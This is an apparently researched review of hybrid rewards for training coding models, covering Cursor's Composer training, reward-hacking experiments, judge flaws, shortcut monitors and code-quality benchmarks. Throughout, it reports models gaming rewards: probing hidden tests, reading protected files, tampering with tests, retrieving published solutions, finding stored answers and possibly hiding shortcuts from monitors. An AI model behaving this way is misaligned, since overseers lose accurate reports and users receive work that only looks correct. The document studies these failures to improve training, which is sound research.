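Cursor penalizes extra work heavily at the start of an attempt and only lightly after a hundred steps. It reasons that users notice every unnecessary step on an easy request but hardly notice one more in a task that takes hundreds of tool calls. Golubev and colleagues instead applied the same penalty to every turn after the tenth. Cursor says its penalty taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

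The main text doesn't specify whether the penalty also applies to failed attempts. If it does, the shorter of two failed attempts gets the higher reward, as in the work of Golubev and colleagues.

Cursor modifies GRPO to limit the harm that small reward terms can do. It doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so training doesn't magnify trivial differences between equally correct rollouts.

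Cursor also removed a step that divides each rollout's contribution by its length. That step penalises each token less in a longer failed attempt, so a token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much as one in a failed attempt of 1,000. Cursor considers minimising such biases crucial, but its report gives no figures for training with and without either change.

When a task outgrows its context window, Composer 2 summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Every token in the chain of summaries and actions receives the same final reward, so training should favour summaries that keep the necessary information. This does not solve the credit assignment problem, because a poor summary in a successful attempt gets the same credit as a good one.

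### Behaviour that needed correcting

Cursor monitored the model during training and occasionally added rewards to correct new habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. The main text gives no cause for that habit. The length penalty may be responsible, because if it were higher for thinking tokens than for tool-call tokens, a model could reduce its penalty by moving its thinking into comments. Cursor doesn't publish the penalty weights that would settle this.

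In another case, the model stopped using every tool except the terminal. Cognition saw the same kind of change in SWE-1.6, so the behavior probably comes from rewarding task success in general rather than from one company's choice of graders.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The gain comes from both the extra pre-training and the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it is weak evidence of what the style and communication rewards contributed. Cursor also separately evaluates code quality with rubrics, but the results section doesn't report a score for it.

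For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a training signal that corrects only the turn where the model made a mistake. It isn't a reward in the usual sense. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls a tool it doesn't have. The training program inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake, computes what the model would probably write with that reminder, and trains the model towards that behaviour.

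Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and warned that this led to more reward hacking. The company said it used monitoring agents to find and diagnose the problems. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and learns tricks there that earn a better reward. This is one reason the company makes training environments resemble users' computers as closely as possible.

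### Disclosures from open developers

A simple test reward is much easier to disclose in full. For DeepSWE, Together AI says the agent gets a positive reward if it submits an answer and passes all the tests. The release includes the dataset, code and training logs, so outsiders can inspect the reward and repeat the training.

Other open-weight developers have disclosed parts of their rewards indirectly. According to Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged in its technical report on GLM-5.2 that the model learned during reinforcement learning to read protected files and probe hidden tests. That strategy can raise the reward only if hidden tests affect it. Alibaba's Qwen team has explained its browser-operating judge in detail. OpenAI has stated that its graders don't see the chain of thought, but that statement doesn't specify what they reward in code.

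The table summarises four of these accounts.

| Developer and model | Date | Tests | Rubric or judge | Other signals | Ablation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, SWE-1.5 | October 2025 | Yes | Rubrics for quality and approach; browser agent | None stated | None |
| Cognition, SWE-1.6 | April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Length penalty | Chart with and without the length penalty |
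| Cursor, Composer 2 | March 2026 | Rewards correctness; method not stated in main text | Rewards style and communication; method not stated in main text | Length and tool-use penalties | None in main text |
| Together AI, DeepSWE | 2025 | Yes | None in training | None | Not applicable; tests are the only reward |

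## How does training exploit a hybrid reward, and what limits it?

Suppose a judge matches human verdicts on about 95% of ordinary patches but approves any patch with a certain kind of reassuring comment, whether or not the patch is correct. If only one patch in a thousand has such a comment, the flaw barely affects the judge's overall accuracy. But once a policy trains against this judge, wrong patches with the comment earn a high reward, so the policy writes more of them. When they make up 60% of its output, the same judge is right about only 38% of the patches (95% of the remaining 40%).

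Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward from a flaw in the score instead of by doing the task. The policy can learn to exploit a scoring mistake only if the mistake recurs with some feature that the policy can produce in its output.

### Which flaws does training find?

A judge can have many flaws, but a policy may exploit only one or two of them in a training run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one it would exploit first. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

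exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of these that the judge wrongly accepts

Training used 256 responses per step. At that size, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that appears in only 0.3% of responses but fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The policy should therefore learn to exploit the more common pattern first, even though the rarer one fools the judge more reliably.

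To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a language model's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that fool some judges, such as stock phrases in place of a solution. The original model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for the model to learn them in 300 training steps. The researchers therefore added varying amounts of them to an earlier round of fine-tuning.

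The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's rate of wrong acceptance alone identified this pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's rate of producing it alone did so in 2.

A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. This happened because the more accurate judge accepted empty answers more often.

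No policy exploited a judge on easy problems. On hard problems, the judge accepts few answers, so a fake answer that it accepts is often the only success in its group of eight. That answer then receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem.

The evidence comes from one small model and patterns the researchers chose and planted, and a coding agent has many more ways to mislead a judge. But it suggests that testing a judge on a fixed set of code isn't enough, because the risk also depends on what the policy tends to write. Cognition's experts, who look for gaps in the graders before training, could use the policy's own attempts to decide which gaps to close first.

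### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, a rising score can mean better work or better tricks, and it's hard to tell which. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to separate the two. One judge marks each answer against a rubric, while another looks only for a planted feature:

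reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features are certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature separately, once on instruction following and once on medical questions, for eight runs in total.

The policy found the feature in six of the eight. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table shows when exploitation began and how closely the feature was linked to good answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

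| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

On both tasks, the policy was quicker to exploit features that tended to accompany good answers. At first, training probably reinforces such features along with the good answers, making them more common. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but it could help explain why web pages kept growing under Qwen's static judges, since longer code may well have accompanied more complete pages early in training.

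The exploitation made the models worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but only 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise. In all three instruction runs where exploitation occurred, the model also ended up scoring lower than the starting model on an instruction-following test.

Wang, Hao and colleagues varied the weight of the bias from 0.3 to 1. Smaller weights delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it, and the same features were slow to appear at every weight. Once the policy had found the fixed layout, its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, regardless of the weight.

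### Does a second score close gaps or open them?

CHERRL adds the bonus regardless of the answer's quality. A hybrid reward for code has the same weakness if it adds a judge's score to the test result. In the table, the judge's score is 1 or 0 and has a weight of 0.5. The last column shows a stricter rule that gives a reward of 1 only if the tests pass and the judge approves.

| Patch | Tests only | Sum | Gate on passing | Both required |
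|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and both accept it | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right, but the judge rejects it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the tests accept it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the judge accepts it | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, but both accept it | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Adding a judge's score to the test reward lets a patch earn reward by fooling only the judge, as in Fan and colleagues' test of an ungated reasoning score. A gate that counts the judge's score only when the tests pass prevents this, as well as the empty programs that quality-only rewards produce.

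Under the sum or the gate, a wrong patch that passes the tests earns less than a right patch that the judge approves, provided the judge recognises the wrong one. Requiring both a test pass and the judge's approval gives the wrong patch no reward, but also gives none to any right patch that the judge rejects. No rule in the table helps when a wrong patch passes the tests and the judge approves it.

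Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong patches, the judge accepts 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the reward requires both to accept, 2% of wrong patches get through, whereas if it adds their scores, 28% can earn some reward. But if the tests also reject 5% of right patches and the judge rejects 15%, requiring both rejects about 19% of them. In practice, some mistakes will coincide, because a patch that handles only the example in the issue can pass both the tests and the judge for the same reason. The 2% also applies only at the start, since training makes the patches that get through more common.

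A gate also changes where a judge's flaws matter. It removes the rare fake solutions accepted by the judge that had so much influence on Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, but the judge's scores still determine the reward differences in groups where every patch passes the tests. A policy trained with a gate might therefore exploit the judge mainly on easy tasks. This follows from the arithmetic, but an experiment on code would have to confirm it.

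### Tuning a judge to agree with people

One response to a flawed judge is to adjust its instructions until it agrees with people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with a judge that rates the quality of code repositories from 1 to 5. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions in several rounds. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning and on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

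If the full set includes the 15, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39 scores, or 41%. But senior engineers scored only the 15. The other 39 scores came from a model that Wahi had calibrated against the engineers' scores, so that model's errors may explain some of the disagreement.

More detailed instructions didn't help. Exact agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of changes, which included rules about particular defects the judge had missed. Agreement rose to 51.9% when Wahi had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after, with no change to the rubric.

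The judge's mistakes favoured code that looked careful. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released the memory it used, and praised its tidy, conventional style, while a human expert gave the service 1. It also gave 4 to a library that contained passwords and silently discarded errors, and described the error handling as defensive. A policy trained on such scores could learn to write code that only looks careful.

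Wahi also ran loops in which a model rewrote the prompts of agents that review contracts. In one case, the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the new prompt made the agent use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the agent was no better at finding defects. These loops changed only the prompts, so this kind of failure can happen without reinforcement learning.

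Wahi lets automatic checks overrule the judge but never lets the judge overrule the checks, so they work like a test gate. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had dropped.

### Errors among the best answers

Even an agreement rate measured on a large and varied set of code can mislead, because it counts all mistakes equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that mistakes about the best answers matter far more in training. They start from a standard result for training that penalises the policy for drifting from its original version. In the ideal solution, the probability of an answer with score r is its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to

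e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model's answers are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. An answer scored 1 then gains 148 times as much probability as one scored 0.5. After training, 63% of the policy's answers come from the top tenth by score, and less than 1% come from the bottom half.

The next table shows how often an answer from the trained policy would beat a random answer from the original one if the score ranked some answers in reverse order, calculated using the formula in *Chasing the Tail*.

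| Score used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 90.0% |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 89.8% |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 59.5% |

A judge could thus train a policy well despite being very poor at comparing bad patches, but it could fail if it can't compare good ones, even if it is good at spotting bad ones. The calculation assumes that training reaches its ideal solution. Real training stops earlier, but many runs have no drift penalty, which leaves the policy freer to concentrate on the highest scores.

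Rubrics are less reliable at comparing answers from stronger models. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for medical, financial and general questions, then checked how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. They agreed for 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. (Ties counted as disagreements, so agreement could fall below 50%.) For code, Gerek and colleagues similarly found that their rubrics barely separated the strongest system's passing patches from its failing ones.

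To improve the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues took the two highest-scoring answers from strong models, had GPT-4.1 identify what distinguished them, and turned the difference into a new or sharper criterion. They then rescored all the answers and repeated the process. After four rounds with answers from a varied group of models, agreement on pairs from the stronger model rose to 47.9%. A policy trained with these rubrics scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 0.300 for one trained with the original rubrics.

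In longer training with the original rubrics, results peaked early and then declined rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline considerably but did not prevent it. The equivalent refinement for patches would be to compare two that pass the tests and add a criterion for whatever makes one better.

### Filtering tasks and watching for shortcuts

A developer can intervene at several points in training, and each remedy leaves something uncovered:

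| Remedy | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out faulty tasks | Before training | Shortcuts around sound tests |
| Monitor trajectories | During training | Shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Refresh the judge | Between rounds of training | Flaws that the new version keeps |
| Hold out a second judge | At checkpoints | Flaws that both judges share |

*The Verification Horizon* reports on the first two for repository tasks. Its filter is an agent that explores the repository, reads the tests and decides whether the task description is clear and whether the tests check what the description asks for. The Qwen team measured the agent's F1 against human labels at 91% for clarity and 81% for the match between tests and description. These figures are for the version that also saw the developers' patch, which improved its judgments of the match.

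Tasks that a policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty, which agrees with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on Verified. The team shows these results only as curves.

The monitor reads the whole trajectory and looks for shortcuts such as retrieving a published solution or tampering with the tests. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. After that, most kinds of shortcut didn't improve an attempt's chance of passing. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. But attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time. They made up only 4.3% of the total, but training amplifies behaviour that is already present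 and succeeds more often than average.

When the monitor detects a shortcut, training applies a penalty. After each training stage, a reviewing agent inspects recent trajectories and adds any new, recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
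| Pass with no detected shortcut ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor determines which passes count as clean, so the clean score isn't independent of it. A policy that learned shortcuts the monitor can't detect would also get a high clean score. The 7.7-point fall in the overall pass rate is modest evidence against this, because the rate should have stayed about the same if the policy had only become better at hiding its shortcuts. But some of the clean passes could still come from hidden shortcuts.

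The 20-point rise in clean passes probably also overstates the gain in skill, because the unmonitored policy gets no credit for tasks where it took a shortcut, even if it could have solved them properly. A fairer comparison would run both policies in an environment where the known shortcuts don't work, and have people review a sample of the passing trajectories.

### Refreshing the judge, or holding one back

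*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so the verifier and the policy must develop together. The verifier guides the policy well at first, but later the policy either exploits its flaws or gets similar scores for everything, until the developers improve the verifier. The team applies this idea by regularly updating the monitor's list, but it doesn't compare the updated list with a fixed one, so its results don't show how much the updates contributed.

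Repairing one flaw at a time may achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that blocked one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it moved on to another after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the new outcome in three of the four runs.

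Still, a fixed judge can remain useful for a whole training run. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted almost none of the empty answers, and no policy exploited it in 300 steps. When Zhu and colleagues trained on contest code with an unchanged reward model, success was still rising after 650 steps. These runs used small policies, so they don't show how long a fixed judge would remain useful for training a much stronger policy.

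A changing judge also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score may come from a better policy or a more lenient judge. A second, fixed judge that never contributes to the reward gives a consistent measure. If the training judge's scores rise and the second judge's don't, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger models from different families as the second judge, on medical and scientific questions. With weak training judges, the rise in reward didn't carry over to the panel's scores. Stronger training judges reduced the exploitation but didn't end it.

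*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed verifiers, cites figures showing that a weak medical judge got worse during training. Of the rubric criteria that it newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. Even accurate marking can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. A strong judge showed no such rise in errors, but other judges that worked without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

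A second judge can also share the first one's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also won undeserved high scores from a judge held back for evaluation. For code, the held-back check could be a set of tests that never affects the reward, or a maintainer review like METR's, instead of another model.

Another safeguard is to include a test case that no honest attempt can pass, so that a pass signals cheating. Wahi's contract tests included one by accident, and agents that reported a perfect score turned out to have found the stored answers. With the leak closed, the score on the same task was 68.1%. GPT-5.2 solved some of the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was a similar warning sign.

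Training logs can also reveal exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers from a run to find a feature that has become more common and estimate when the change began. It has no access to the separate rubric score or the planted bonus. In the six exploited CHERRL runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the six. The main comparison includes only runs with a planted bias that the policy exploited, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm when the policy isn't exploiting the reward.

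## Do hybrid rewards produce better code than tests alone?

A hybrid reward could help a coding model pass the tests on more tasks, or write code that is better in ways the tests don't check. Suppose a model trained on tests alone passes 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 30 of those patches. If a hybrid reward raises these figures to 70 passing and 35 mergeable, the model solves more tasks, but half of its passing patches are still not good enough to merge. If the result is instead 60 passing and 40 mergeable, the code is better even though the pass rate stays the same.

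Most published gains are in test performance. The hybrid reward in *SWE-RM* added 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, and ExecuCritic added 3.4 points across six benchmarks, all scored with tests. Test scores don't measure whether the passing code became easier to read or change.

Researchers seldom measure much besides correctness. In Kadam's review, 124 of the 628 studies train a model to write better code. Of these 124, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality other than the one they were trying to improve, and about a fifth used human evaluation.

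The best direct evidence for the second kind of gain is still a blind comparison by Robeyns and Aitchison, in which annotators usually preferred code from a model trained with a quality score. But the comparison covered only one small model writing short programs, and that model also wrote correct code more often.

### When one tool supplies both the reward and the result

Yao and colleagues had much larger gains with REAL, but the detector that supplied the reward also graded the finished model. The function `find_user` shows why this matters. It uses an f-string, a Python string with variables inserted directly into it, to build its database command. Suppose a detector looks only for f-strings in such commands. A policy can satisfy it by joining the pieces with plus signs:

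`query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

The reward rises from 0 to 1 even though the original attack still works. If the same detector computes the benchmark score, that score also rises from 0 to 1. Testing the model on new tasks doesn't reveal the error, because the detector makes the same mistake on them. A judge that overrates long comments causes the same problem if it is used both to train and to evaluate the policy.

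Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, and a re-evaluation in which static analysers overestimated the security of generated code by a factor of 7 to 21. According to the review, studies are stronger if they count a quality score only when the code passes its tests and evaluate the result with a different instrument, but few do both. Only five of the 628 studies trained with a reward model to improve readability or maintainability.

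An independent measure of code quality has to make different mistakes from the reward. A second analyser may not be independent, since SonarQube, a popular one, can import reports from Pylint and Bandit. A judge model from another company is more independent, but may judge readability poorly. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Human reviewers are closer to what developers care about, though they also disagree with each other. The most direct measure of maintainability is whether later changes to the code succeed, which Patel and colleagues tested with CodeThread.

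### Ten techniques under the same conditions

Kadam searched three databases for studies published between July 2021 and October 2026. A study qualified if it applied a technique to a language model and reported at least one number for the readability, maintainability, speed or security of the code. Claude Opus 5.5 screened 6,942 titles and abstracts and extracted the data from the full texts, and Kadam reviewed its decisions. A second person repeated samples of this work and agreed with the model on 91% of the screening decisions, but on only 79% of the judgments about whether a technique had helped or harmed. The review leaves out 687 reports whose full text Kadam could not retrieve.

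The studies reported an improvement in the targeted quality for 76% of the techniques they evaluated. To test how well these results hold up, Kadam ran ten techniques on up to four models. Some change the prompt, some have the model revise its code after criticism or analyser warnings, and three train the model. One of those three uses reinforcement learning with GRPO and rewards code that passes the tests and has no analyser warnings. Kadam trained only two models, both from Google's Gemma 4 family.

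Many techniques call the model several times, so they could score higher just because they get more attempts. To account for this, Kadam compared them with best-of-k selection using the same number of calls. With four calls, the model writes four solutions. A program discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt, then picks the remaining solution with the fewest warnings, weighted by severity. The table shows results for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. The judge is Claude Opus 5.5, and the last column comes from CWEval, which runs functional and security tests.

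| Method | Analyser issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score (1–5) | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 49.5% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 55.4% |
| Revision after analyser warnings | 10.2 | 3.94 | 56.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 56.2% |

Revision after warnings removed the most issues, but the judge rated the resulting code well below code selected as the best of four. Reinforcement learning removed 6.3 more issues per 1,000 lines than selection, but its other two gains over selection are within the margin of error. With the other Gemma model, the judge did rate the trained model's code higher, by 0.17 points. Human raters, pooled over both models, scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. These ratings are consistent with a modest improvement, but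 not with one as large as the fall in warnings would suggest.

Reinforcement learning had an inconsistent effect on correctness. Compared with selection alone, it lowered the larger model's score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, from 94.0% to 88.3%, and raised the smaller model's from 86.4% to 92.9%. It made no detectable difference to either model on programming contests held after their training data ended.

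None of the ten techniques trains a model on tests alone, so the experiment can't show what the analyser's part of the reward added. Also, most of the tasks are short Python functions, and the human raters were Kadam and colleagues from the same company.

In a broader comparison, Kadam tested 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Only one beat best-of-k selection on its main target by more than the margin of error, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance, and 22 did worse. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than selection did, but only 6 produced a larger share of code that was both working and secure.

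Code quality can also improve without a quality reward. Across thirteen current models, those that solved more contest problems had fewer maintainability issues (a correlation of −0.96) and higher judge scores (0.90). A hybrid reward that makes a policy more capable might improve its code quality as a side effect. These correlations are only suggestive, since the models differ in almost every aspect of their training, possibly including whether it rewarded quality.

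### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, defines good code as a patch that the project's maintainers would merge. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 open-source repositories and spent over 40 hours on each. They also chose the grading criteria, which use several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Tests, which a language model can adapt to the patch's function names and wording |
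| Existing code still works, and the style rules hold | The project's own build, test and lint commands |
| The agent's tests are meaningful | They must fail on the unrepaired code |
| The patch stays within scope | Limits on which files change and by how much, sometimes with a model checking where |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | A judge with written criteria |

Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other patch scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

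One task is to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

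Task authors checked the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and by writing a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would fail. Cognition claims 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but it applies this figure to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

At launch, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all the tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7% and Kimi K2.6, the best open model, 3.8%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The newer version of the benchmark gives 0 to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

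A model can raise its FrontierCode score without writing better code if it clears the blockers on more tasks. Kadam found that the quality criteria lowered frontier models' scores by only 1.25 to 7.59 points. Dividing the score by the pass rate, which Cognition also reports, gives the average quality of passing patches. For example, a score of 36% with a pass rate of 40% means that passing patches earned 90% of the available points on average.

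Cognition also trains coding models on the principles behind FrontierCode, so a high score for one of those models could partly reflect being trained and graded on the same idea of good code. The outside maintainers reduce this risk. The tasks are private, which stops models from training on the answers but also means other researchers can't inspect the criteria.

### Code that has to keep changing

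A shortcut in code may cause no trouble until several changes later. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs across 36 problems split into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text, then adds two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes and finally three more languages. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its existing code, but not the hidden tests or its earlier conversation.

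Orlanski and colleagues measure verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Their other measure, erosion, shows how far complexity has piled up in a few functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines (mass 200), and two functions that each have a complexity of 5 and 25 lines (mass 25 each). Its erosion is 200/250, or 0.80.

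Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. In one case, Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, repeating nearly identical code for each of seven options. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written repositories, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the repositories. Erosion also grew about five times as fast in the agents' code, but that comparison is looser because the researchers compared growth per stage of a new program with growth per sampled commit in an existing project.

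Orlanski and colleagues also tested Composer 2, which Cursor trained partly with a style reward, and its base model, Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 passed the core tests at 52.6% of stages, compared with 39.8% for Kimi K2.5. Both had an erosion score of 0.72, and verbosity was 0.45 for Composer 2 and 0.44 for Kimi K2.5. On these measures, the training improved correctness but barely changed quality. The style reward may still have helped, because training on tests alone might have lowered quality, and Cursor may have rewarded aspects of style that erosion and verbosity don't cover.

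A prompt had a larger effect. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which wasteful patterns to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But it also passed every test at fewer stages, 9.2% compared with 14.8%. The unprompted figures come from each model's best run, so luck may explain some of that drop. Even so, there is no sign that the tidier code was easier to extend. For most models, the prompts lowered the starting level of both measures but didn't stop them from rising.

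Erosion would also be a questionable reward because it has the same loophole as other complexity scores. Splitting the large function in the example above into three could lower erosion to 0.

### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out whether a hybrid reward improves what tests miss, researchers could train the same policy on the same repository tasks with three rewards:

- tests alone
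- tests plus a learned verifier that predicts test results
- tests plus a rubric for readability, scope and maintainability

The verifier is a control: like the rubric, it can give different scores to attempts that all pass the tests, but its training labels contain no direct information about quality. If the rubric does better than tests alone but no better than the verifier, the benefit may come from having any finer-grained score. The rubric and verifier scores should count only when an attempt passes the tests and should have the same small weight, with no division by the group's standard deviation.

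Judges and verifiers take computation to run, so the test-only policy should get enough extra rollouts to match the hybrid policy's total computation. The comparison also needs several training runs for each reward, perhaps five.

Maintainers would then review patches that pass the tests, without knowing which policy wrote them. They should compare patches for the same tasks. Otherwise, a policy that solves more hard problems could look worse because hard problems tend to produce messier patches. Since this comparison covers only tasks that every policy can solve, the researchers should also estimate the share of all tasks for which each policy produces a mergeable patch. As in METR's study, the sample should include human patches as a baseline. Nobody who wrote the rubric should review the patches, or the evaluation would become circular again.

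Two more experiments would make the results easier to interpret. An agent not involved in the training could attempt a later change on top of each patch, as in CodeThread. The researchers could also give the test-only policy a short instruction to write clean code. If that works as well as the rubric, the extra training isn't worthwhile.

The review would cover about four times as many AI-written patches as the 296 that METR's four maintainers reviewed. Suppose maintainers would merge half of the test-only policy's passing patches, roughly the share METR found. The researchers would then need about 390 patches per reward for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With five runs per reward, that means 78 tasks and one patch per task from each of the 15 trained policies, or 1,170 reviews in all. They would need more if results vary widely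 between training runs.
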